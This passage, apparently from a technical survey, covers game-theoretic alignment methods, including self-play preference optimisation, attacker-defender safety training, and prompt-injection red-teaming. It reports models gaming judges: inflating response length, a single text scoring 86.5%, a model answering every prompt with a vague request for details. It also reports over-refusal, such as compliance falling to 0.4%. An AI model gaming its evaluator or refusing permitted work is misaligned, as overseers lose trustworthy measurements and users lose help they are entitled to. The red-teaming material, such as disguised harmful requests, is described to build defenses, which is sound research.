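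Fresh sampling is therefore the best-supported explanation for much of the gain, though the teacher also contributes a good deal in DNO. INPO's results suggest that its loss can help further, but they are weak evidence that seeking an equilibrium is the reason. A developer whose preference data show no clear cycles should start with well-tuned online DPO and adopt a game method only if it does better in a matched comparison.

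### How the measurements mislead

In the main runs by Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the teacher's responses, rated the candidates, supplied the opponent's responses and judged the results. In each round, a GPT-4o response was the winner in 23% to 67% of the new pairs. The student may therefore have learned to write like GPT-4o, and GPT-4o may have rated it higher for the resemblance. A judge's bias towards students trained on data from the same or a related model is called preference leakage. Li and colleagues (2026), cited by Tsai and colleagues, found an average leakage score of about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the result, and 3% to 9% when the two models came from the same family. These figures come from other settings, so subtracting them from the DNO results would be a mistake.

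A model can also raise its win rate by writing longer responses. Over three rounds, the average response grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. Rosset and colleagues saw the same pattern and called it optimisation "towards a spurious signal". In the first round of their largest run, the average length more than doubled and the raw win rate rose from 7.0% to 10.7%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 10.8% to 9.0%.

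The benchmark can be gamed even with the length correction. Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote a single text designed to fool the judge, submitted it as the answer to every prompt, and got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. This shows that useless answers can score highly, though it doesn't mean that DNO's students exploit the judge in the same way.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports win rates of 67% to 70% for plain DPO on Gemma-2-9B, using the same family of training data that gave 54.4% in the table above. SPPO's score on Llama moved from 32.8% to 38.5% between the two papers from overlapping teams, and this 5.7-point difference is larger than several of the leads in the table.

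Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. Two of their pipelines used the same two-point margin and scored 43.9% and 37.7%, a gap as large as the effect of removing some parts of the recipe. Switching between two learning rates changed win rates against an older GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points. They did little tuning of their online DPO baseline, which finished at 29.9%, below the untrained model. Tsai and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from the gap between that score and DNO's 45.3%, although it looks like a decisive win for DNO.

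A gain on one benchmark can also hide losses on others. In Rosset and colleagues' main run, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 22.6%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 63.5% to 54.2%.

### A checklist for a fair test

- Use an independent judge. It should come from a different model family than the teacher and annotator, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. Reporting results at matched lengths, and trying a constant response on the judge, would expose the two artefacts above.
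- Match the baselines. Online DPO and SimPO should get the same starting model, prompts, teacher responses, annotator, number of updates and tuning effort. A model that simply imitates the teacher's responses shows how much the comparisons add. Tune on separate prompts, so that the final test doesn't influence the choice of settings.
- Repeat the training. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a raw win rate is about 1.8 points, so two independent evaluations need to differ by about 5 points before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing both models prompt by prompt can reduce this error, but only several training runs reveal how much luck in training matters.
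- Publish a head-to-head table. Each method should face every other method as well as the fixed opponent. A fixed opponent alone can give a different order, as it did for MPO and Nash-MD in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.
- Estimate exploitability, which the duality gap measures. Each frozen policy should face a newly trained opponent with the same budget, and the opponent's win rate should come from new prompts. A cheaper test collects candidate responses from several models and picks the one that does best against some samples from the policy. Fresh samples must then decide its win rate, since the pick may owe its record to luck.

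## Changing the players or the order of moves

The methods described so far train a policy against copies of itself, and both players answer at the same time. Other designs change the number of opponents, show the user several answers, let one player see the other's answer before responding, compute the equilibrium only when a prompt arrives, or treat the user as a player.

### More opponents

A policy that trains only against its latest version can improve on that version while getting worse against others. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* proposes a game with n players (MNPO) to counter this. Player i maximises

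average of P(y_i preferred to the other n − 1 responses) − β × KL(π_i, π_ref)

The update replaces the one-against-many comparison with an average of pairwise win rates:

π_{i,t+1}(y) ∝ G_t(y) × exp(η × W_t(y))

G_t(y) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the opponents give to y, and W_t(y) is the average win rate of y against them. If all the players are identical, G_t is the current policy and the formula reduces to the basic self-play update. Cai and Zheng (2026) also point out in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that the two-player Nash policy is already an equilibrium of the game with averaged win rates, so solving the larger game brings no stronger guarantee. Any benefit has to come from opponents that differ from one another.

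In the main variant, the opponents are earlier versions of the policy. For a pair in which the annotator preferred y to y′, the loss with squared distance is

[log(π(y)/π(y′)) − Σ_j λ_j log(π_{t−j}(y)/π_{t−j}(y′)) − target]²

The weights λ_j set the influence of each earlier version, and the target is a fixed gap. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B, one earlier version made A twice as likely as B, another made it four times as likely, and each version has a weight of one half. The geometric mean of these ratios is 2.8. With a target of 0.5, the new policy should raise this ratio by a factor of exp(0.5) = 1.65, to about 4.7. INPO fits this scheme with two opponents, the current policy and the reference policy, so MNPO mainly adds older versions.

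Another variant gives each player its own reward model, for instance one for safety and one for conciseness. The players' payoffs then no longer add up to a constant, the convergence proof fails, and this variant has no formal guarantee. The experiments trained Gemma-2-9B for three rounds, with GPT-5-mini as the judge:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
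| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| MNPO, earlier versions as opponents | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |
| MNPO, three players with different reward models | 56.0–59.6% | 50.3–51.2% | 7.07–7.52 |

MNPO's lead over INPO on AlpacaEval is smaller than the sampling error for 805 prompts. Its 4.2-point lead on Arena-Hard is more promising, but that test has only 500 queries. The paper also highlights AIME-24, a mathematics competition on which the two-player methods scored zero and MNPO scored 3.33%, or one problem out of 30. A single reward model labelled the pairs for the main variant, so those labels contained no cycles. The results therefore can't show that more opponents help with cyclic preferences.

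The older versions may make training steadier, but the developer has to keep several checkpoints and tune their weights. The variant with different reward models also produces several policies, and the developer has to choose one to deploy.

### Several answers to choose from

Cai and Zheng use a larger game for a different purpose, to get a win rate that holds against every possible rival on every prompt. Their model offers k answers and the user picks one. The model wins a comparison if the user likes at least one of its k answers as much as a rival's single answer.

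With k answers, the best rate that any method can guarantee in general is k/(k + 1), which is 50% for one answer, 67% for two, 75% for three and 90% for nine. A single ordinary policy can achieve this rate by drawing k independent responses, so the developer doesn't have to train a model to compose a set of answers.

Cai and Zheng define a game with k + 1 players to find this policy. Each player submits one response, and the payoff is the probability that a random user prefers that response to all k others. If every player uses the same equilibrium policy, then by symmetry each response is the outright favourite with probability at most 1/(k + 1). No player can gain by deviating, so no rival response can beat the other k more often than that. The k answers therefore win at least k/(k + 1) of the time.

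In the running example with k = 2, the equilibrium is about 38% A, 34% B and 28% C. Two draws from it win at least 82% of comparisons with any single answer. This exceeds the general guarantee of 67% because a tie between identical answers counts in the model's favor. Two draws from the two-player Nash mixture (50% A, 20% B and 30% C) guarantee only 74%.

The gap is wider when one answer has a narrow majority. If 51% of users prefer A to B and the rest prefer B, the two-player Nash policy always answers A, so even after ten draws, 49% of users would still prefer B. With two draws (k = 2), the equilibrium makes A and B almost equally likely, and no single answer beats both draws more than 12.5% of the time.

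This diversity weakens the guarantee when the user sees fewer answers than the designer planned for. A policy built for k answers guarantees only ℓ/(k + 1) when it shows ℓ < k of them. If a policy built for four answers shows only one, it guarantees 20%, compared with 50% for the ordinary Nash policy. The guarantee also requires the model to give some probability to any response that is the favourite of more than 1/(k + 1) of users. With three answers, that includes a response that 30% of users like best and everyone else considers harmful, unless the designer rules it out beforehand.

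Training is possible in principle. Choosing at random among all the policies produced during training comes within ε of the optimal rate after about 1/ε² updates, but the developer has to store every policy. For a broad class of preferences, Cai and Zheng also recast the problem as a two-player game that one model can solve by self-play. COMAL's last policy converges in that game, but they don't say how fast, and they ran no experiments on language models. The promise also depends on the final choice among answers. Users may not want to read nine answers, and an automatic selector can pick the wrong one.

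### A follower that sees the answer

Independent draws often repeat an answer that the user has already rejected. In Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback, Pásztor and colleagues train a follower to improve on the leader's response y after seeing it. Without the KL penalties, which apply to both players, the objective is

max over π of (min over ω of the average of P(y ≻ y′))

where the leader's policy π produces y from the prompt, and the follower's policy ω produces y′ from the prompt and y.

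In the running example, the leader answers A, its safest choice against a follower. The follower replies with C, which 60% prefer to A. If the user rejects C as well, the follower responds to C with B, which 75% prefer to C. The sequence A, C, B shows every group its first choice within three answers. Three independent draws from the Nash mixture would show only about 69% of users their first choice.

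The sequence works because the preferences form a cycle. If A instead beats every alternative, even by 51% to 49%, the follower's best reply to A is to repeat A, since a tie is better than a loss. The minority then never sees its favourite answer, so the k-answer policy serves that minority better.

The follower learns faster than the leader, because the leader's payoff is informative only if the follower replies well. The follower's task is also more stable than in self-play, since the best reply to a given answer stays the same even as the leader changes. In practice, one model plays both roles. As follower, it is prompted with the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it, and the follower's part of the loss has a larger weight. The known guarantee applies to the average of the policies, not the last one, and assumes that training can set each probability separately.

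For the smaller experiments, Pásztor and colleagues built a preference model from five reward models, one for each quality rated in the HelpSteer2 dataset, such as correctness and verbosity. Each cast one vote. The votes on 20 responses per prompt produced at least one cycle for 57% of prompts. Some of these cycles may be errors, because four of the five reward models agreed with held-out ratings only 59% to 65% of the time.

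At 0.5B parameters, the follower's answers won 80% of comparisons with the starting model, against 73% for the leader's and 72% for Nash-MD's. The advantage over Nash-MD shrank with size:

| Size of the Qwen2.5 model | Leader against Nash-MD | Follower against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| 1.5B | 37.7% | 51.1% |
| 3B | 36.2% | 49.3% |

The leader was still improving when the 3B model's training stopped, so longer runs might narrow the gap. But the baseline was the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD, which did much worse than the log-ratio version in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. The follower also uses two generations where Nash-MD uses one.

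Generating a second answer doesn't by itself explain the gain at 0.5B parameters. When Nash-MD was asked to improve its own answers, the new answers beat the old ones in 49% of comparisons. The trained follower won 60% of comparisons against Nash-MD's answers, 67% against those of a model trained by standard RLHF and 80% against the untrained model's. These models all started from the same Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the experiment shows transfer between differently trained versions of one model, not across model families as Pásztor and colleagues describe it.

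More rounds improved the score only slightly. With each side judged on the best of its answers, the method's score against the starting model rose from 74% with one answer to 77% with two, then levelled off. The 1.5B model, trained with equal weights on the two roles, won 85% of comparisons with its starting point, but it did so by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details.

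The largest run used an 8B Llama model that had received only instruction tuning, with a 70B model as the annotator. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as using a required format.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 67.5% |
| Same start, trained with DPO by its developers | 33.4% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 71.7% |
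| Follower | 44.6% | 61.9% |

The judge preferred the follower's answers, but they followed checkable instructions less often. The starting model had the same weakness in the follower's role, scoring 59.9% on IFEval, possibly because the prompt is longer. A developer who uses the follower has to generate a second answer and should check that the revision still does what the user asked.

Games with the same order of moves can have different payoffs. Cai and colleagues list methods in which a policy leads and a reward model follows. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), two policies start from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the payoff measures how much five preference models disagree about the pair of responses.

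### Computing the equilibrium when the prompt arrives

A developer may want a Nash policy for a model whose weights it cannot access, such as one available only through a paid interface. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) presents a method called Best-of-Nash that leaves the model unchanged. The method draws N responses to the prompt, has a preference model compare every pair, solves the resulting game with a linear program, and picks a response at random with the equilibrium probabilities. In the running example, if the samples include A, B and C and the preference model is accurate, the method produces the Nash mixture.

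A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with a self-play update that uses the previous win rates to look ahead. It returns the average of its policies. Storing that average is impractical for a neural network but easy here, because each policy is a list of N probabilities.

The guarantee depends on ε, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the preference model on pairs of the base model's responses, and on the coverage C, which is 1 divided by the probability of the base model's least likely response. Hosseini and colleagues prove that with at least 4 × log(2/ε) × C samples, the duality gap of Best-of-Nash is at most 3εC. If three answers are equally likely and ε = 0.01, 64 samples keep the gap to at most 0.09. In free text, some responses are extremely rare, so C is enormous and the bound is useless. A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no method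 with the same information can avoid a gap proportional to εC.

The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. Hosseini and colleagues drew 64 responses from an 8B Llama model and had another model compare the chosen response with a reference answer, presenting the two in both orders. The table gives win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

| Method | TLDR (summaries) | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
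|---|---|---|---|
| One response from the base model | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

Each dataset supplied 100 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate can reach 5 points. The gains of about 25 points are clear, but the gain on TLDR is less certain. On TLDR, both methods came close to a version of the model fine-tuned with DPO. But the table compares a choice among 64 candidates with a single draw, so it doesn't show how much of the gains came from the equilibrium and how much from having many candidates.

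Retraining takes a lot of computation once, whereas this method takes extra computation for every prompt. In these tests, each prompt required 64 generations and 2,016 comparisons. The method also inherits the preference model's biases, and it can't choose a good response that the base model never produces. It suits a small number of important prompts better than a busy chat service.

### The user as a player

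In all of these games, people judge the responses but make no moves. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, make the user a player who can ask a vague or a detailed question. The assistant can answer directly, ask for clarification, or answer and add a question that continues the conversation. In their example, each cell gives the user's payoff and then the assistant's:

| | Direct answer | Answer and further question | Clarifying question |
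|---|---|---|---|
| **Vague question** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Detailed question** | 0, 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |

The only equilibrium is a vague question with a direct answer, which gives each side 1, although another outcome would give each 3. At that better outcome, only the user gains by deviating, from 3 to 4, while the assistant would drop from 3 to 1. The table therefore doesn't quite fit Zhu and colleagues' description of the game as a prisoner's dilemma in which each player has an incentive to defect. The remedy is for the assistant to ask for clarification first. The user's best reply is then a detailed question, which lets the assistant give the fuller answer.

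The trained model writes such a table as part of its reasoning before it answers. It looks for the cell with the highest social welfare, which Zhu and colleagues define as

√(U × L)

where U is the user's payoff and L the assistant's. The cell with 3 and 3 scores 3, while the cell with 4 and 0 scores zero, so the model can't ignore either side.

Reinforcement learning uses the same formula as its reward, with U and L now calculated from the finished response. U is 50% answer quality, 20% a score for suitable length and 30% a score for short reasoning. L is 40% quality, 20% length and 40% a score for writing the table in the right format and solving it correctly, so the assistant's "welfare" is partly a reward for using the method. No user makes a move during training, and the reward doesn't measure whether the payoffs in the table match what real users want.

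Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on writing, mathematics, ambiguous questions and safety prompts. Social welfare was 7.2% higher on average with GTAlign than with the best alternative reward, but GTAlign maximises this quantity. Including the assistant's payoff in the reward lowered U, the paper's measure of the user's payoff, on three of the four datasets compared with rewarding U alone. On the ambiguous questions, for example, U was 0.656 with GTAlign and 0.735 when the model was rewarded only for U.

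In the user study, three people rated answers to 20 questions from each dataset from 1 to 5. GTAlign averaged 4.15, compared with 3.73 for a model fine-tuned on example answers and 3.46 for the starting model. The study left out the models trained with other rewards, so it doesn't show whether GTAlign scored higher because of the game or because of reinforcement learning in general.

The explicit table also lets a provider change the model's behaviour without retraining, by stopping the model after it writes the payoffs, editing them, and letting it continue. In one example, subtracting a cost per token from the user's payoffs turned a clarifying question into a direct answer, which suits customers who pay by the token. Zhu and colleagues warn that a provider could use the same step to favour its own profit. They argue that a visible table makes this easier to audit and that the welfare formula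 protects the user, since welfare falls to zero when the user's payoff does. Both safeguards are weak if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the provider also controls the numbers that go into the formula.

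## Training a model against a learned opponent

GTAlign assumes that the user benefits from a good answer. Some users instead want a harmful answer and disguise their requests to get it. A developer can train a model on a fixed list of such prompts, but attackers will try prompts that aren't on the list. Attacker-defender training replaces the list with a second player that keeps writing new prompts as the model improves.

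### The players and their payoffs

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this training called Self-RedTeam. In each round, the attacker rewrites a plain request, making a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. A judge, here a small classifier, then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

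A single model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions, and its reasoning in each role is hidden from the other. The defender gains when its answer is harmless and loses when it is harmful. It also gains from refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and loses from answering harmful prompts or refusing harmless ones. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's, so the game is zero-sum. The prompts must include harmless requests, because otherwise the defender could do well by refusing everything.

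### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues analyse a simplified game in which an unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores zero or more. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely, including prompts that the attacker never sends.

Suppose instead that some prompt got an unsafe answer. The attacker could hold the defender to −1 by sending only that prompt, so the defender's equilibrium score could be no higher than −1. But the defender could score zero by refusing everything, so the strategies would not be an equilibrium.

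The proof assumes that a bare refusal scores zero, so the defender has a safe option on every prompt but can score higher with an answer that is both safe and helpful. If refusals received the top score, the theorem would still hold, but refusing everything would be an optimal strategy. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a zero-sum payoff of this kind, in which every round starts from a harmful goal and a refusal can receive full marks.

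The proof also treats the answer to each prompt as fixed, but a language model samples its answers at random. A defender that scores 1 on nine samples out of ten and −1 on the tenth still averages 0.8. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out that the guarantee therefore holds only on average. They use a stricter solution, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give a best response to every possible prompt, even those the attacker would not send. If every prompt has a safe fallback answer, then every answer the defender gives at this equilibrium is safe.

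### Why training falls short

Neither theorem shows that training reaches the equilibrium. The attacker in Self-RedTeam is a language model, and training never includes prompts outside the limited range it can produce. As in preference self-play, the weights are shared, so fixing one answer can make another worse. "Safe" means only that the judge scored the answer as safe.

The training rewards also differ from the theorem's payoff. Both roles get extra reward for using the right format, and the attacker gets extra reward for keeping the intent of the original request. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as limits on the permitted strategies, so the guarantee covers only attackers that stay within them. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 74% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a safety dataset, and after training it still did so for 37%.

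### A different payoff and a different judge

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a zero-sum payoff makes the attacker's task too easy. If a prompt makes the defender produce gibberish, the attacker wins, because gibberish neither refuses a harmful request nor helps with a harmless one. The attacker can therefore succeed by confusing the defender, without misleading it about the purpose of the request.

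Their method, AdvGame, pays the attacker for a coherent answer of the wrong kind:

| Original request | Defender gains from | Attacker gains from |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe answer on a related subject | Compliance |
| Harmless | Compliance | A safe answer on a related subject |

The payoffs no longer add up to a constant, so the minimax theorem doesn't apply. With a KL penalty for each player, the game still has exactly one equilibrium if training can set every probability separately. The defender's best answer to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, so we can solve for the defender first and then the attacker. In that idealised setting, the defender could learn from any source that covered every prompt. In practice, an attacker is useful because training time is limited and the attacker finds the prompts worth training on.

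Paulus and colleagues also replaced scores with pairwise judgements. Language models score answers inconsistently, which a policy can exploit, but they are more reliable at choosing the better of two answers. The attacker and defender are separate models because a model that can write harmful attacks is unsafe to deploy.

The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns give the share of harmful answers on HarmBench, another safety test, and on WildJailbreak.

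| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 61.8% |
| Judge gives scores | 14.1% | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| Current models generate the training text | 19.9% | 49.5% | 60.6% |

The change in the last row has the largest effect. In the full method, slowly changing averages of the two models generate the prompts and answers, which steadies the training. All four versions use the same payoffs, so the table supports using the pairwise judge but doesn't show whether dropping the zero-sum payoff helped.

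### Learned opponents against fixed prompts

Three studies include a version without a learning attacker. The table shows how each model handled disguised requests from WildJailbreak, along with its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. The studies used different judges, so the numbers are comparable only within a study.

| Study and training | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
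|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B** | | | |
| Before training | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed prompts | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Learning attacker | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| **MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| Before training | 70.1% | 99.2% | 33.7% |
| Fixed prompts | 12.7% | 49.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 23.5% |
| Learning attacker | 19.8% | 96.8% | 33.2% |
| **AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
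| Before training | 69.6% | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| Frozen attacker | 16.6% | – | – |
| Learning attacker | 8.5% | 94.4% | 27.6% |

Training against a learning attacker produced a safer model in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. In MAGIC, it produced a slightly less safe but much more useful model than training on fixed prompts, which led the model to refuse half of the harmless requests that looked suspicious.

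The fixed prompts in the first two studies were plain requests, so they may have done worse partly because the model never saw a disguised request. A frozen attacker, which disguises requests but doesn't adapt, is a fairer control. Compared with a frozen attacker, an adapting one halved the harmful answers in AdvGame. In MAGIC, it lowered safety by seven points but recovered ten points on AlpacaEval.

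Usefulness also depends on the rest of the training. Both trained versions of Self-RedTeam in the table had extra supervised training on the original model's answers to harmless prompts. Without it, the win rate on AlpacaEval fell to 21% with the learning attacker and 22.5% with fixed prompts.

When Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 31.6% to 4.7% with AdvGame and to 16.8% with Self-RedTeam. However, AdvGame used a larger judge and far more computation, up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs versus two to four hours on four GPUs for Self-RedTeam. On Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame lowered harmful answers from 25.0% to 7.4%, but the model's answer rate on disguised harmless requests also fell from 98.8% to 69.9%.

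### A run at production scale

OpenAI has used the approach on its own products. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker earns a reward when the defending agent follows the planted instructions, while the defender has to ignore them and finish its original task. The attacker can try out drafts on the defender before submitting an attack.

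In smaller controlled runs, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against frozen attackers, even when the frozen attackers could also test their drafts. The full run used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a production GPT-5 model. OpenAI then added the attacker's prompts to the training of GPT-5.6, which resisted 95.9% of one especially difficult family of attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models differ in many other ways, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the attacker's prompts. When tested on kinds of attack and settings kept out of its training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

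### How the games fail

Training gives an attacker little incentive to find new tactics once one works. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. When they trained the defender too, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. The sign of this problem is that attacks become less varied while their success rate stays high.

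Attacks can become repetitive even when the defender adapts. This happened when Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained both sides with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, and two published remedies failed to fix it. Wallace and colleagues had the same problem with a single defender and solved it by training against many defenders with different weaknesses. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, instead reward the attacker directly for variety. A repetitive attacker also leaves old weaknesses untested, so Wang and colleagues store past failures and replay the worst and least-practised ones until the model handles them.

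Excessive refusal can look like success if a study reports only attacks. Wang and colleagues lowered the success rates of six kinds of attack on Qwen2.5-7B from between 39% and 95% to 3% or less, but a model that refused every request would score even better. Tests with harmless requests reveal excessive refusal. Liu and colleagues tested a rival method that perturbs a model's internal states during training, and found that Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmless requests had dropped from 92.4% to 0.4%.

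Both players can also learn to exploit the judge. In AdvGame, the version with a scoring judge appeared to earn better rewards during training but was less safe and less useful in independent tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues add simple checks that don't rely on the judge. For example, the defender gets no reward if it answers an English request mostly in another script, which had been a way to evade scoring. Evaluating with an independent judge is a broader check. Liu and colleagues trained with one classifier and evaluated with another, and the safety gains remained.

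A game can also be used to find the judge's mistakes. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, two policies compete, one to raise the disagreement among preference models and the other to lower it. On new data, the trained policies found more comparisons where the models disagreed strongly and the verdict was wrong. People could then label those cases.

Gains often shrink on attacks unlike those in training. MAGIC reduced harmful answers to one set of disguised prompts from 36.5% to 2.3%, as scored by the classifier that supplied its training reward. Against an attacker that worked over several turns and had ten different attempts, the attack success rate fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%. AdvGame cut the success rate of readable, automatically refined attacks on Qwen2.5-7B to 10% or less, but attacks built from optimised strings of characters still succeeded 25% of the time. Developers should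 therefore keep whole types of attack out of training and test the method on those.

### Opponents that supply the training signal

In other games, the opponent supplies the contrast that the policy learns from and does not write prompts. Cai and colleagues group several such methods as generator-evaluator games.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, in which a model learns to tell human text from the output of its own earlier version. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), the description of a training toolkit, gives the steps:

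1. Take prompts with human-written answers.
2. Have the current model answer each prompt, and keep a frozen copy of it as the reference policy.
3. Train with the DPO loss, with the human answer as the winner and the model's answer as the loser.
4. Replace the reference policy with the trained model and repeat.

Unlike self-play on preferences, SPIN needs no preference labels. It always treats the human answer as the winner, even when the model's answer is better. Once the model produces each answer as often as the human data do, every answer loses as often as it wins, so the model has nothing left to learn. The human data therefore limit what SPIN can achieve. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) mixes the original model into the reference policy to keep repeated rounds from moving the model too far from its starting point.

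*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) makes the reward model the policy's opponent. The two train in turns so that the reward model adapts to the policy's changing responses. The policy raises its expected score, and then the reward model widens the score gap between high-quality reference answers and the policy's answers. A KL penalty limits how far the policy can shift, and a second penalty keeps the reward model consistent with people's comparisons of responses. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) applies a similar contest to the model's internal representations.

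Developers can sometimes solve an adversarial training problem without training an adversary. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) starts with the problem of finding a policy that does well against an adversarially chosen reward model, and shows mathematically that adding an ordinary supervised loss to DPO solves the same problem.

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, let the opponent choose the preference data. The policy leads, and the follower picks the worst data close to what was observed. For each pair of responses, let the margin ξ be the policy's implied score for the preferred response minus its score for the other. The objective is

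max over π of (min over α of the average of log σ(ξ) under α)

where σ is the logistic function and α is any distribution that the follower can reach by shifting the observed margins by at most ε on average. Such a shift can lower the objective by at most ε. This is true of every policy, because log σ(ξ) never changes by more than ξ does.

Chu and colleagues also note that if the margins can take any value, the worst case is the ordinary DPO objective minus a constant, ε, so the game has the same solution as DPO. That contradicts their theorem that DPO can do far worse under large shifts. In practice they restrict the margins to a range and approximate the loss with straight lines, which makes the follower give some pairs more weight than others. Any advantage over DPO has to come from those changes.

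The experiments started from 2,000 human-labelled pairs, after which the model ranked its own responses to new prompts over three rounds. Mistral-7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 9.0% for DPO on the 2,000 pairs alone. It still reached 19.8% with the follower switched off (ε = 0), so most of the gain came from the extra self-labelled data. The follower added 4.6 points, about as much as the four points lost when the approximation used seven lines instead of six.

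Chu and colleagues then reversed a quarter of the human labels to test robustness. Mistral's win rate fell from 26.9% to 19.7%, while Llama-3-8B's rose from 33.3% to 43.7%. The researchers suggest that the noise prevented overfitting, but large random variation between training runs is at least as likely an explanation.

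## Getting honest reports from people and models

Chu and colleagues reversed preference labels to simulate noise, but an annotator who cares how the final model behaves can choose which labels to reverse. Incentive-compatible rules are meant to prevent this by making honesty the annotator's best strategy. Similar rules can reward models for grading or answering honestly when nobody can check the result.

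### Why exaggeration can pay

In the running example, reward maximisation selects B, which wins 55% of its comparisons on average, against 52.5% for A. The group that ranks A over B over C can get A selected instead by misreporting its preferences. If a quarter of its members (10% of all annotators) claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 50% and A comes first. But if all its members make this claim, C's average rises to 62.5% and reward maximisation selects C, the answer they like least.

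*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) links this incentive to the way reward models average win rates, and suggests that rules that select the Condorcet winner are harder to manipulate. The Nash equilibrium is one such rule, but it can still be manipulated. With honest reports, it gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30%. If 10% of annotators, all from the same group, falsely claim to prefer B to A, then A beats B with only 55%, and the equilibrium becomes 62.5% A, 25% B and 12.5% C. The false reports raise A's share because they shrink A's winning margin over B, and C's share is proportional to that margin.

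The strictest incentive-compatible rules are strategyproof, which means that honesty is a participant's best strategy whatever the others report.

### Charging for influence

Suppose a provider can train one of two models, X or Y, for three groups of customers. The table shows how much money each model is worth to each group.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 6 |
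| Group 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |

The provider picks the model with the higher reported total, which is X. Each group then pays the value that the others lose because it took part. Without group 1, the provider would have picked Y, which is worth 9 to the other two groups. They get nothing from X, so group 1 pays 9 and keeps a benefit of 1. Groups 2 and 3 pay nothing because removing either one would not change the result.

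Group 2 could make Y win by claiming that Y is worth 8 to it. But Y is worth only 3 to the others, and without group 2 they would have got X, which is worth 10 to them. Group 2 would therefore pay the difference of 7 for a model worth 6 to it.

Economists call this the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, and it extends the second-price auction. A group's net benefit is

its own value for the chosen model + the others' reported value for that model − a number it can't affect

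If a group reports its value honestly, the provider picks the model that maximises the sum of the first two terms, so the group can't gain by lying alone. This doesn't stop groups from gaining by lying together. For example, if groups 2 and 3 both claim 11, Y wins and would still win if either one were left out, so neither pays anything.

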